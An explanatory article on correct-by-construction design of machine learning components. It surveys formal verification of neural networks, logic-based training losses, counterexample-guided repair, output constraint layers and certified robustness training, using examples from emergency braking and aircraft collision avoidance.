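# Correct-by-construction design of machine learning components

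## What the challenge asks for

Correct-by-construction design is a way of building hardware or software so that the design process also produces a proof that the system meets its requirements. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to state requirements and prove whether a design meets them. Chip designers use such methods routinely. In machine learning, by contrast, engineers usually train a component on data and then test how it behaves.

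Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) asked in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* whether a learned component could come with such a proof from the start. The paper first appeared in 2016 and was published in a journal in 2022. Throughout, they have aimed for AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematically stated requirements.

### Verifying a design and constructing one

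Formal verification starts from three inputs. S is a model of the system. E is the environment model, a mathematical description of the surroundings in which the system has to work. Φ (phi) is the specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the system must do. A verifier is a program that tries to settle whether S meets Φ in E, in symbols

S ∥ E ⊨ Φ,

where S ∥ E stands for system and environment running together. With a "no" the verifier usually returns a counterexample, a concrete run on which S violates Φ. With a "yes", some tools also return a proof that another program can check. For many AI systems the question is undecidable in general, so a real verifier may also give up.

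All of this assumes that S already exists. Correct-by-construction design starts from Φ and E and tries to find an S together with a proof that S ∥ E ⊨ Φ. Seshia and colleagues draw on two models from older engineering. One is chip design, where an engineer describes which values move between which registers on each clock tick, and software translates that description into a layout of gates in several steps. Checks between the steps catch an error before the next step builds on it. The other is reactive synthesis, where the algorithm itself guarantees a correct result. It takes a requirement over time, such as "every request eventually gets a reply", and constructs a controller that meets the requirement whatever inputs arrive, or reports that no such controller exists.

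Neither model fits neural network training as it stands. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts a network's numerical parameters to lower its average error on a set of examples, and a low average proves nothing about inputs outside that set. Training also doesn't produce a series of meaningful intermediate designs that an engineer could check one by one, like those between a circuit description and its gates.

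### How the request changed between 2016 and 2022

The first version of the paper, a July 2016 white paper for a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University, listed five challenges: environment modelling, formal specification, system modelling, the generation of training and test data, and scalability. Correct-by-construction design was not among them. In the October 2017 version, Seshia and colleagues combined the last two into a single challenge about "computational engines" and added correct-by-construction design. They called it perhaps the toughest of the five and doubted that designers could meet it in many settings, including autonomous driving.

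The 2017 request was fairly loose. It asked for ways to synthesise a suitable training set and update it as needed, to synthesise the structure of the model and perhaps its features, and to train in a way that draws on Φ and E. The 2022 version breaks the design of a component from scratch into five parts:

1. design the dataset;
2. synthesise the structure of the model;
3. generate a representative set of features, the properties of the input that the model works from;
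4. choose the hyperparameters (settings that a designer fixes before training, such as the size of each adjustment) and other aspects of the learning algorithm;
5. automate the debugging of the model, or of the specification, when synthesis fails.

The fifth part is new in 2022 and is important because the right repair depends on why training failed. When reactive synthesis fails, the engineer learns that no controller can meet the requirement. But training can fail to produce a provable network because the requirement is impossible, the network is too small, the data is poor, or the verifier is too weak to find a proof that exists.

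The 2022 text gives three principles for the challenge, up from one in the 2017 text. The first is formal synthesis of the component. Here the text cites losses that penalise violations of a logical rule, certified robustness, and loops in which a learner receives counterexamples and tries again. The second is safe learning, in which an algorithm tunes a controller only inside a safety envelope that engineers computed beforehand. The third is runtime assurance, which means monitoring the system in operation and stepping in when the assumptions behind the proof fail.

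The 2022 version omits the remark about the toughest challenge but still expresses the doubt behind it. It describes these design methods as being in their infancy and says that solutions are emerging for some of the five parts. It also acknowledges that there will always be environments for which nobody has a provable guarantee, which is why it makes runtime assurance a separate principle alongside synthesis.

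### The emergency-braking example

The running example is a car with automatic emergency braking. S consists of a camera, a deep neural network that detects and classifies objects in the camera's images, a braking controller, and the mechanics of the car. E contains the other vehicles, the pedestrians, and the driver.

One might begin with a specification for the network: report a pedestrian exactly when the image shows one. Turning that into a formula requires a formal definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, and nobody has one. The difficulty lies in the task, so a detector that engineers wrote by hand would run into it as well. The authors' way out is to specify the whole car. The requirement becomes

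Φ = G₍₀,T₎ (dist(t) ≥ τ),

where G means "at all times in the interval" and dist(t) is the distance to the obstacle at time t. The car must always stay at least τ metres away. The formula contains no images and no neural network.

Engineers still need to know what Φ demands of the network. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, worked out a way to derive this. They simulate the car with two imaginary classifiers in place of the real one. The first is always right; call U⁺ the set of starting conditions from which the car then meets Φ. The second is always wrong, and U⁻ is the corresponding set. From a start in U⁻ the car stays safe even with a useless classifier, and from a start outside U⁺ even perfect vision does not help. The network's answers make the difference only in

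U⁺ \ U⁻,

which they call the region of uncertainty. The derived requirement is that the network classify correctly on images from this region. (The argument treats the always-wrong classifier as the worst one possible, which is plausible when a missed obstacle only costs braking time.)

A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 values, far too many to search, so Dreossi and colleagues varied only three features of a road scene: the sideways position of the car ahead, its distance, and the brightness of the picture. In their simulation, the braking car starts at up to 40 miles per hour and up to 60 metres behind a stationary vehicle. Radar covers the last 30 metres, so the classifier matters only beyond that. They scored each run by its safety margin, which is positive if the car meets the requirement (here, no collision) and negative otherwise.

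With the image classifier AlexNet, starting at 25 miles per hour and 40 metres gave a margin of −24.60 when the other car stood in the middle of a dim road. Starting at 27 miles per hour and 45 metres gave −23.86. Moving the other car to the side of the road, where AlexNet recognised it, raised the second margin to +9.09. Some candidate failures were harmless. At 28 miles per hour and 50 metres, the margin stayed at 9.93. A second network, Inception-v3, misclassified a car less than five metres away, but this had no effect because the system does not use the camera at that range. Counting classification errors alone would not have revealed these differences.

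The method does not prove safety, because it only searches for violations and the boundaries of U⁺ and U⁻ come from sampling. Dreossi and colleagues say that one cannot expect to prove correctness for models of this kind. A proof would need a verifier for the two simplified cars and a systematic way to cover the whole region between them.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) formulates the derivation in logic. Let M₁ be the conventional part of the system, M₂ the sensor and the network, and P the requirement on the whole system. An algorithm computes an assumption A, ideally the weakest one, such that M₁ meets P whenever perception satisfies A. If M₂ always satisfies A, the whole system meets P. A model checker can verify that M₁ meets P under A. Formally checking that M₂ always satisfies A is infeasible, because the network is complex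 and there are no good mathematical models of the sensor or of random outside conditions. The paper instead proposes monitoring A while the system runs and extracting local specifications from it for training and testing the network. Here too, a system-level requirement can yield a precise target for the learned component, but not a way to build a component that provably meets it.

### What the proof depends on

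A sceptic can question the value of such a proof even if it is valid, because the car can still crash if Φ leaves out something that matters or if something happens that E rules out.

Seshia and colleagues largely accept the premise. They write that it may be impossible even to define all the variables that E should contain for a car in rush-hour traffic. If E is so permissive that other drivers may do anything, some accident is always possible and the verifier reports many unrealistic counterexamples. Narrowing E to avoid this brings back the sceptic's worry.

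For Φ, they propose a system-level specification, because a minimum distance is much easier to state correctly than the appearance of a pedestrian. For E, they propose deriving from the system a set of assumptions about the environment that are enough to guarantee Φ, and choosing assumptions that the car can check with its own sensors as it drives. By 2017 they had done this only in simple cases, and the 2022 version still says the approach needs more work before it is practical.

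To handle the failure of a monitored assumption, the proposed approach uses the Simplex method, an older design for fault-tolerant control. A complex, unverified controller runs the system in normal operation, and a decision module switches to a simple, verified backup early enough for the backup to keep the system safe. The safety proof then needs to cover only the backup controller and the switching rule. *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework that Seshia helped to develop, implements this design as a module with an advanced controller, a safe controller and a safety specification. It provides a guarantee for every well-formed module and was tested on a surveillance drone. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) extends the framework to distributed robots and includes a safe way to switch back to the advanced controller, so that the robot does not use the safe controller longer than necessary.

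This is a good answer for a learned controller, but a much weaker one for the emergency-braking car, where the learned part is perception. If the decision module gets its information about the road from the same faulty network, nothing triggers a switch when the network misses a pedestrian. The 2022 version leaves open whether a controller can be designed to overcome the limits of the perception that feeds it. It also notes that existing runtime frameworks cover specific classes of system or need monitors that engineers design by hand.

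Monitoring the environment model also has practical problems. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes using a shield, a component that blocks actions after which safety could no longer be guaranteed. (KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion.) The shield normally applies only while the observed motion fits the environment model in the proof. In early experiments, the driving simulator, which is presumably much more predictable than a real street, diverged so much from that model that the shield would have been off across most of the possible states. The researchers therefore relaxed the check to cover only whether the car is inside the set of states that the proof treats as safe. This keeps the shield on, but the check no longer confirms that the car moves as the proof assumes.

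Seshia's later work still makes the dependence on E explicit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he co-wrote, defines a guaranteed safe system by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and the guarantee holds with respect to the world model. That model need not be complete, but it should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, if feasible by including too many possibilities rather than too few.

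*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, including Seshia, 2025) returns to emergency braking but uses a weaker, probabilistic requirement: the car must keep its distance in at least a given share of cases, with a given confidence. The car estimates distance with a radar, a laser sensor and a learned camera system, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. If both makers' conditions hold, the radar and laser readings are within some error ε of the true distance. The median is then also within ε, because it is either one of those two readings or a camera reading that lies between them.

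An engineer can prove this in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and run all the tests under the remaining conditions. Vin and colleagues obtained a stronger guarantee this way than by testing the whole car with the same amount of computation. In good conditions, the proof does not depend on what the learned component does. In bad conditions, the evidence comes from simulating finite runs on scenes drawn from a distribution the engineer has specified. This is a sensible way to build a car, but it does not make the network correct by construction.

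### Proofs about the training code

A proof can also concern the program that does the training. The 2022 version cites Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, as an important step towards correct-by-construction components. They wrote a training system called Certigrad in Lean and proved that

𝔼[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇θ 𝔼[cost(g, X)].

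The right side is the true gradient of the expected loss, which is the direction in which changing the parameters θ of a model g raises that loss fastest. The left side is the average of the gradients that the program computes from random samples X. The theorem therefore establishes that the program's gradients are correct on average, provided the model satisfies conditions such as the existence of the gradients and integrals involved.

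A toy example shows how attempting a proof exposes bugs. Suppose a programmer enters 1/(1 + eˣ) as the derivative of log(1 + eˣ). Lean reduces the claim to 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is false. The right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have used. In Certigrad, the process caught two errors in a short piece of code for reusing intermediate results. The proofs add no computation at run time. When Selsam and colleagues trained a small image model on handwritten digits, the loss fell as fast as in TensorFlow, a standard library, and each pass through the data took 7% longer. However, the theorem holds for exact real numbers, while the computer uses rounded ones, and the fast matrix routines came from an outside library that the team had not verified.

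More importantly, the theorem does not cover the trained model's behavior. If the training data contained no pedestrians, Certigrad could compute every gradient correctly and the resulting network could still miss every pedestrian on the road. A network trained with buggy code may still satisfy Φ, and a verifier can prove this by examining the finished network, without trusting the code. *TorchLean* (2026) brings proofs about training code and proofs about trained networks closer together by letting engineers define, train and verify networks inside Lean. Lean checks results from outside tools against the same formal definition of the network.

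Seshia's most recent statement on the subject, *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026), emphasizes checking the output of learning. It describes "certifiable machine learning", in which a system delivers a result together with a certificate that others can verify. The learning procedure can then be opaque, as long as its output passes the check.

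## Learning from a logical specification

Engineers can incorporate a logical formula into learning through the loss, the training examples, or the network's last layer. For example, suppose a network outputs a score y₁ for a dangerous action and a score y₂ for a safe one. The specification is that y₁ ≤ y₂ for every input in some region, such as all inputs where another aircraft is close. All three methods can use this formula, but they differ a lot in what they guarantee about the trained network.

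### Penalties in the loss

A differentiable logic translates a formula into a numerical loss that gradient descent can reduce. DL2, one of the first such logics designed for neural networks, turns y₁ ≤ y₂ into the penalty

max(0, y₁ − y₂).

An output of (3, 2) has a penalty of 1, and an output of (2, 3) has a penalty of 0. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes DL2 as a logic in which "and" becomes a sum of penalties and "or" becomes a product. The sum is zero only if both parts hold, and the product is zero if either part holds.

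Training then minimises the average, over the training data, of

λ · (prediction loss) + (1 − λ) · max over x′ in the region of penalty(x′),

where λ sets the balance between accuracy and the rule. The maximum is the penalty at the worst input in the region. Computing it exactly is too expensive, so the training program approximates it with a search. It starts from a random input, takes small steps that raise the penalty, and moves back whenever it leaves the region. Researchers call the same search an attack when they use it to test a finished network.

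The 2022 version of Seshia's paper cites semantic loss, a related method that uses probabilities. It treats the network's yes-or-no outputs as independent, each true with the probability the network assigns it, and takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds. Suppose the rule is that exactly one of two labels is true, and the network gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. The rule holds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the loss is −ln 0.74, or about 0.30.

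As with ordinary training, a low loss on samples does not prove that the network follows the rule throughout the region. The search for the worst input can stop at a local peak and miss a higher one. The average penalty can also be small despite violations, since breaking the rule by 1 on a thousandth of the region adds only 0.001 to the average.

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, extended this kind of training from small cubes around training examples to any box, with a separate range for each input. Boxes suit controllers, whose inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle. Their main test used a small network that steers a gliding drone by shifting its centre of mass. One requirement was that the output stay between 0.184 and 0.19 when the drone is near its path at a suitable angle. After ordinary training,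 23% of random samples met this requirement, and none met it under attack. After training with DL2, all the random samples met it, and 95% met it under attack, but the controller's typical error roughly tripled, from 0.00036 to 0.00104, on an output that ranges from 0.181 to 0.193. The researchers did not run a verifier, and they write that loss-based methods give almost no formal guarantees.

A year later, *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci et al., 2026) compared several existing logics with a new one, Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), and did run a verifier. The verifier checked a random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per case. The table gives averages over five training runs.

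| Requirement | Training loss | Survived attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rank footwear above the right item of clothing, or the reverse | DL2 | 99.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| | QLL | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% |
| Predict exactly one of each pair of opposite faces of a die | DL2 | 90.0% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| | QLL | 51.5% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Keep the right digit on top under small pixel changes | Gödel (a fuzzy logic) | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
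| | DL2 | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| | QLL | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

The verifier found a counterexample in every case that it neither proved nor left undecided. For clothing and footwear under DL2, that was about a third of the cases, although the attack had broken only 0.2%. For digits under Gödel logic, the verifier refuted nearly every case, while the attack had failed to break almost all of them. Testing with attacks alone would have greatly overestimated how often these networks meet the specification.

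The shape of the loss is probably part of the reason. DL2's penalty is flat at zero once the rule holds, so it gives gradient descent no direction from there. QLL removes the cut-off and uses y₁ − y₂, which keeps falling as the network favours the safe action more strongly. For "and" it uses a smoothed maximum, (1/p) log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ), where a and b are the losses of the two parts. Both parts always affect the gradient, and a larger p brings the result closer to the ordinary maximum. The gains are real but uneven. The 46.0% for digits has a standard deviation of 23 points across runs, and Flinkow and colleagues call their experiments purely demonstrative.

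DL2 has a theorem that a formula holds exactly when its loss is zero, but training almost never reaches exactly zero. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) interprets every loss value. In quantitative linear logic (QLL), e raised to the power of minus the loss is the degree to which the formula is satisfied, and also the degree to which the logic can prove it. For example, an output of (3, 2) satisfies y₁ ≤ y₂ to degree e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and for this comparison a degree of at least 1 means that it holds. However, the theorem applies only to one given input. The logic does not express "for every input in the region", so an attack search is used instead. There is also no known bound showing that a low QLL loss implies satisfaction across a region. A better loss makes a later proof more likely, but a verifier still has to produce that proof.

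### Learning from counterexamples

Instead of hoping that training covers the region, one can put the verifier inside the learning process. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, describe the general scheme as an exchange between a learner and an oracle. The learner has a set of candidate programs and knows the specification only through the oracle's answers. In the most common version, counterexample-guided synthesis, the exchange runs as follows:

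1. The learner proposes a candidate that fits all the examples so far.
2. The oracle looks for an input on which the candidate violates Φ.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to its examples and returns to step 1.
4. If it finds none, the loop ends with the current candidate.

The guarantee the loop provides when it ends depends on the oracle. A complete verifier finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so if it finds none, the network is proven to satisfy the specification. A falsifier, such as the attacks described above, can miss counterexamples. If it finds none, the network is well tested but may still violate the specification.

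*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) gives an example in which whether repair terminates depends on which counterexamples the verifier returns. A model with a single parameter θ outputs θ − x, and the output must be at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1. The learner starts at θ = 0 and always picks the smallest θ that handles the counterexamples so far. If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, the learner moves to θ = 1 and the next check succeeds. But a verifier that may return any counterexample could return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. The learner fixes each one, but θ never gets past 1/2, so the loop runs forever.

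Jha and Seshia studied how the kind of counterexample affects what a learner can synthesise when there are infinitely many candidate programs. They compared arbitrary counterexamples, minimal ones (the smallest in some ordering), and ones no larger than the positive examples (examples of correct behaviour). With unlimited memory for past examples, a learner can synthesise the same classes of programs from arbitrary counterexamples as from minimal ones, but strictly fewer from the size-limited kind. With limited memory, arbitrary and minimal counterexamples are still equally powerful, but the size-limited kind lets the learner synthesise some classes that the other two do not, and vice versa. Jha and Seshia call this result counterintuitive.

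Arbitrary and minimal counterexamples have equal power in the sense that they allow the same classes to be learned. The example with θ is consistent with this because it considers only one very cautious learner. A learner that rounded θ up to the next whole number would finish after a single counterexample.

If the set of candidates is finite, the loop always ends, because every counterexample eliminates at least the candidate just proposed. The number of counterexamples needed is at least the teaching dimension of the set, which is roughly how many examples a helpful teacher would need to single out the hardest target. The guarantee that the loop ends is of little use for neural networks, because a network with 13,000 32-bit weights has 2^416,000 possible settings, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that a new candidate handles all the old counterexamples.

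For real-valued models, Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop ends when the output is linear in the input and the verifier returns the worst violation. The worst violation then always occurs at one of the input region's finitely many corners. A similar argument covers single neurons. For neural networks with unbounded inputs, they constructed a case in which the loop never ends. The case engineers care about most, a full network with bounded inputs, was still open in 2023. In such a network, the worst input can lie anywhere inside the region and can move every time the weights change.

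The experimental results looked better than the theory, although some repairs failed. On networks for digit recognition and aircraft control, a verifier that stopped at the first counterexample usually led to a repaired network sooner than one that searched for the worst one, even though it often needed more rounds. For the digit network, starting with a falsifier was faster still. The verifier ran only once the falsifier found no more counterexamples, and its last call proved that the network met the specification.

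When a loop fails, the engineer faces the debugging problem from the 2022 list. For linear models, Boetius and colleagues wrote down the requirement at every corner and solved all the inequalities together, which finds a repair whenever one exists. On linear models from a database index, with the tighter of two error limits, this method repaired 72%, so the other 28% had no solution. Two existing counterexample loops repaired 58% and 30%, so both failed on some repairable models. Nobody has a comparable method for deep networks.

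### Constraint layers

A constraint layer makes the violation impossible in the first place. It sits at the end of the network and moves every output into the permitted set. For y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0, let a = (1, −1), so that a·y = y₁ − y₂. If a·y is at most 0, the layer leaves y alone. Otherwise it outputs

y′ = y − a (a·y)/(a·a).

For y = (3, 2), a·y is 1 and a·a is 2, so the layer subtracts (0.5, −0.5) and returns (2.5, 2.5), the nearest permitted point.

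The proof is to multiply the formula by a, which gives a·y′ = a·y − a·y = 0 for any y. Neither the input nor the weights appear in this equation, so the result holds for every input and all weights, including those of an untrained network. A verifier doesn't need to analyze the network, so the network's size doesn't matter. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. On a real computer, rounding could leave y₁ slightly above y₂, so a careful engineer would require a small margin.

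With several constraints, fixing one can break another. HardNet, a layer from 2025, enforces many affine constraints (linear inequalities with a constant term) with one formula, but the constraints must be independent and there can be no more of them than outputs. If they are not independent, the corrected output can fall outside the permitted set. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions in *CAffNet*. For every group of constraints no larger than the number of outputs, their layer computes a point where all constraints in the group hold with equality. It discards the points that violate any other constraint and outputs the remaining one nearest to the original output. They prove that at least one point always remains if a permitted output exists.

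The drawback is the number of groups, which can reach 2ᵐ − 1 for m constraints, or about a million for 20. However, the layer can also learn which point on the boundary to output. In the two-output example, it could return (4, 4) instead of (2.5, 2.5) if that served the task better. Zhao and colleagues report no violations and a mean squared error 73% lower than that of a network trained with penalties.

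Many requirements allow separate options with a forbidden gap between them. A car may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but steering midway between the two would hit it. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) handles such non-convex sets of permitted outputs when they consist of several pieces, each bounded by affine constraints. A second network estimates which piece is closest, and the layer projects the output exactly onto that piece. If the estimate is wrong, the output is still permitted but further from the original than necessary. In tests on a double integrator, a textbook system in which the controller sets an object's acceleration, the controllers stayed safe in every run that started in a verified set.

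Guarantees are weaker for general nonlinear constraints. Layers such as DC3 and FSNet reduce the violation step by step, and Zhao and colleagues class the guarantee for these layers as asymptotic, meaning it would be exact only after infinitely many steps. Chung and Kousik similarly point out that other iterative layers stop within some tolerance of the permitted set, so they can still violate the constraint slightly.

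All these layers need a formula that a program can evaluate on each input and output, so they can't enforce the pedestrian rule from the braking example. They also don't ensure that the network is good at its task, since a network whose outputs are permitted but useless still satisfies Φ.

### The routes on aircraft networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became a standard test for these methods. The original system looks up advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which is too large for many drones, so researchers compressed the table into 45 networks with 300 hidden neurons each. Each network scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. One of the ten standard requirements is that "clear of conflict" must not get the top score when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

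*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 9 of the 45 networks met all their requirements after ordinary training. The paper compares two remedies. One is ART, an earlier method that adds a correctness loss to training. Unlike DL2's penalty, which is computed at sampled points, this loss is computed from sound bounds, which the network's true outputs can never cross, so a loss of zero proves that the network is safe. Training may never reach zero, but it did for all 45 networks. Accuracy fell by nearly 6 percentage points, to about 94%, and it fell just as much on the 9 networks that were already safe.

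The other remedy, Leino and colleagues' own self-correcting layer, checks which requirements apply to the current input, finds an order of the scores that satisfies them, and rearranges the scores to match. Suppose the scores are (100, 900, 300, 140, 500) and the first, "clear of conflict", must not be the lowest. The layer can return (300, 900, 140, 100, 500), which fixes the violation and keeps the second option on top. Leino and colleagues prove that the output is always safe if any safe order exists, and that the top choice changes only when safety requires it. All 45 networks became safe with no measured loss of accuracy, and the layer added about a quarter of a millisecond per decision.

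The accuracy figures make the layer look somewhat better than it is. The original training data was not public, so accuracy here means agreement with the original networks on 5,000 random inputs per network, and those networks score 100% by definition. None of these inputs required the layer to change the network's top choice, but such inputs exist, and including them would lower the layer's measured accuracy.

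A second test in the same paper, on predicting whether two vehicles will collide, shows how much the value of the proof depends on the specification. Each of the 500 requirements specified the answer for inputs in a small box around one chosen input. The original network met 328 of them, ART 481, and the self-correcting layer all 500. But the layer only enforces answers that the specification already contains for inputs in those boxes, and it leaves the network's predictions unchanged everywhere else.

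## Certified training

Certified training reduces a sound bound on the worst violation of the specification, as ART did for the aircraft networks. Most of this research is on image classifiers and a specification called local robustness, which requires the network to give the correct label to an image and to every slightly altered version of it.

"Slightly altered" usually means that each colour value may change by at most a radius ε. At ε = 2/255, each value can move up or down by up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Researchers report clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. They also report certified accuracy, which is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct label under every permitted change.

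### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes sound bounds by passing a range for each value through every layer. If ranges with centres μ and radii r enter an affine layer Wx + b, the outputs have

centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry made positive. The usual nonlinear step, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), turns a range from l to u into one from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

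Take a tiny network with inputs x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, each of which may change by 0.1. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

The network's margin, the score of the correct label minus the score of the other label, is h₂ − c·h₁. The network is right as long as the margin is positive. The affine rule gives x₁ − x₂ a centre of 0.2 and a radius of 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4. Likewise, h₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 0.8 − 0.4c.

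With c = 2.25 the bound is −0.1, and the proof fails. Yet the network is robust, because the true minimum is 0.1, at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3. The bound is loose because IBP treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on x₁. It combines h₁ = 0.4, which requires x₁ = 0.7, with h₂ = 0.8, which requires x₁ = 0.5.

With c = 1.5 the bound is 0.2, and the same cheap calculation proves the property. Training makes this kind of change to the weights by minimising the ordinary classification loss at the worst-case bound. With two labels, the loss is

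log(1 + exp(−lower bound on the margin)).

The loss computed from the bound falls from 0.74 to 0.60 as c decreases from 2.25 to 1.5. Because the bound is sound, this loss is never lower than the true worst-case loss, which is 0.64 for c = 2.25.

A stronger verifier could have proved the property at c = 2.25 as well. Branch and bound splits the input region into smaller ones until the bounds on each are tight enough. Halving the range of x₁ gives lower bounds of 0.125 and 0, and halving the second piece again gives about 0.11 and 0.05, so all three pieces have a positive margin. Verifiers use this method on finished networks, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, which makes it impractical to run on every image at every training step.

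### Mixing bounds with attacks

Training on IBP bounds alone greatly reduces accuracy. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) compared the main methods under one protocol, using a seven-layer network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary training reached 91.27% clean accuracy. IBP training for a radius of 2/255 reached 67.49% clean accuracy and 55.99% certified accuracy. Training on bounds tighter than IBP's usually produces worse networks, which researchers attribute to a less smooth training loss, with sudden jumps that hinder gradient descent.

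Adversarial training, which trains on the worst altered images that an attack can find, instead produces networks that are accurate but hard to certify. In the same comparison, the network classified 88.67% of unaltered test images correctly, and 72.41% under a strong attack. But the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each, though the network may well be robust on most of them.

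Two methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, combine the approaches. SABR runs an attack to find a bad input and then applies IBP to a small box around it, inside the full permitted region. The smaller box gives tighter bounds and restricts the weights less. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average,

(1 − α) · (adversarial loss) + α · (IBP loss),

where α sets how much the provable bound counts.

Neither loss is a sound bound on the worst case, because SABR's box leaves out part of the permitted region and MTL-IBP averages a bound with the result of an attack. A low training loss therefore does not prove that the network is robust, even on the training images. A branch-and-bound verifier must prove this after training, one image at a time. These methods are correct by construction only in the loose sense that they produce networks that are easier to verify.

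### How much the newer methods gain

Each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing methods at one setting each can mislead. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, gave each method 300 tuning runs per benchmark and kept the settings that no other setting beat on both accuracies.

Two other papers from 2026 add distillation, in which a network learns partly from a "teacher" network. Both use an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture as the network being trained. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents CC-Dist, which trains the network to bring its internal features closer to the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which trains the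 network to predict on an attacked image what the teacher predicts on the clean one, and adds the IBP loss.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The tuned methods have several good settings, of which it shows one per radius.

| Method | Source | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 71.40 | 55.54 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
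| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 81.96 | 64.11 | 54.93 | 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 | 64.54 | 54.18 | 35.27 |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.59 | 64.43 | 55.18 | 35.05 |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |

At the small radius, the newer methods are clearly better than IBP on both clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255, they gain 3 or 4 points of clean accuracy, but certified accuracy stays at about 35% for all methods. IBP training dates from 2018, so there has been very little progress on this harder task since then.

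The small differences between the newer methods probably don't mean much. Kaulen and colleagues treat gaps of up to half a percentage point as noise, and AD-CERT's lead over MTL-IBP at either radius is barely larger than that. Results also depend heavily on details of the setup. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist with their own teacher, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, compared with the 64.60% they quote from the original work. They name the teacher as the main remaining difference between the two setups. They report 28.19% as the best certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but Kaulen and colleagues reached 30.67% by tuning the older MTL-IBP.

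Many of these scores are also too high. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by looking at results on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same so that their main results would be comparable. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 tuning on a fifth of the training images, which they had set aside, and used the test images only for the final evaluation. At 2/255, the new results were worse for every method, and at 8/255 they were almost always worse. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. (Setting images aside may also leave fewer to train on, which could explain part of the drop.)

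Still, the training makes networks much easier to verify. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, De Palma's verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 test images for the adversarially trained teacher and 64.4% for the network that learned from it.

### What interval analysis cannot prove

IBP itself may be the obstacle behind the plateau. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows that IBP has a basic limit even with three points on a line. Suppose −2 and 2 have a negative label and 0 has a positive one. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier could be robust at every radius below 1. The paper proves that no ReLU network, of any size or shape, lets interval analysis verify this robustness for all three points at every radius below 1.

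The function f(x) = 1 − |x| shows the difficulty. It is robust at every radius below 1, and a network can compute it as

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For inputs between −r and r, IBP lets both ReLU terms be as large as r at once, although one of them is always zero. Its lower bound is 1 − 2r, so the proof around 0 works only when r is below 0.5.

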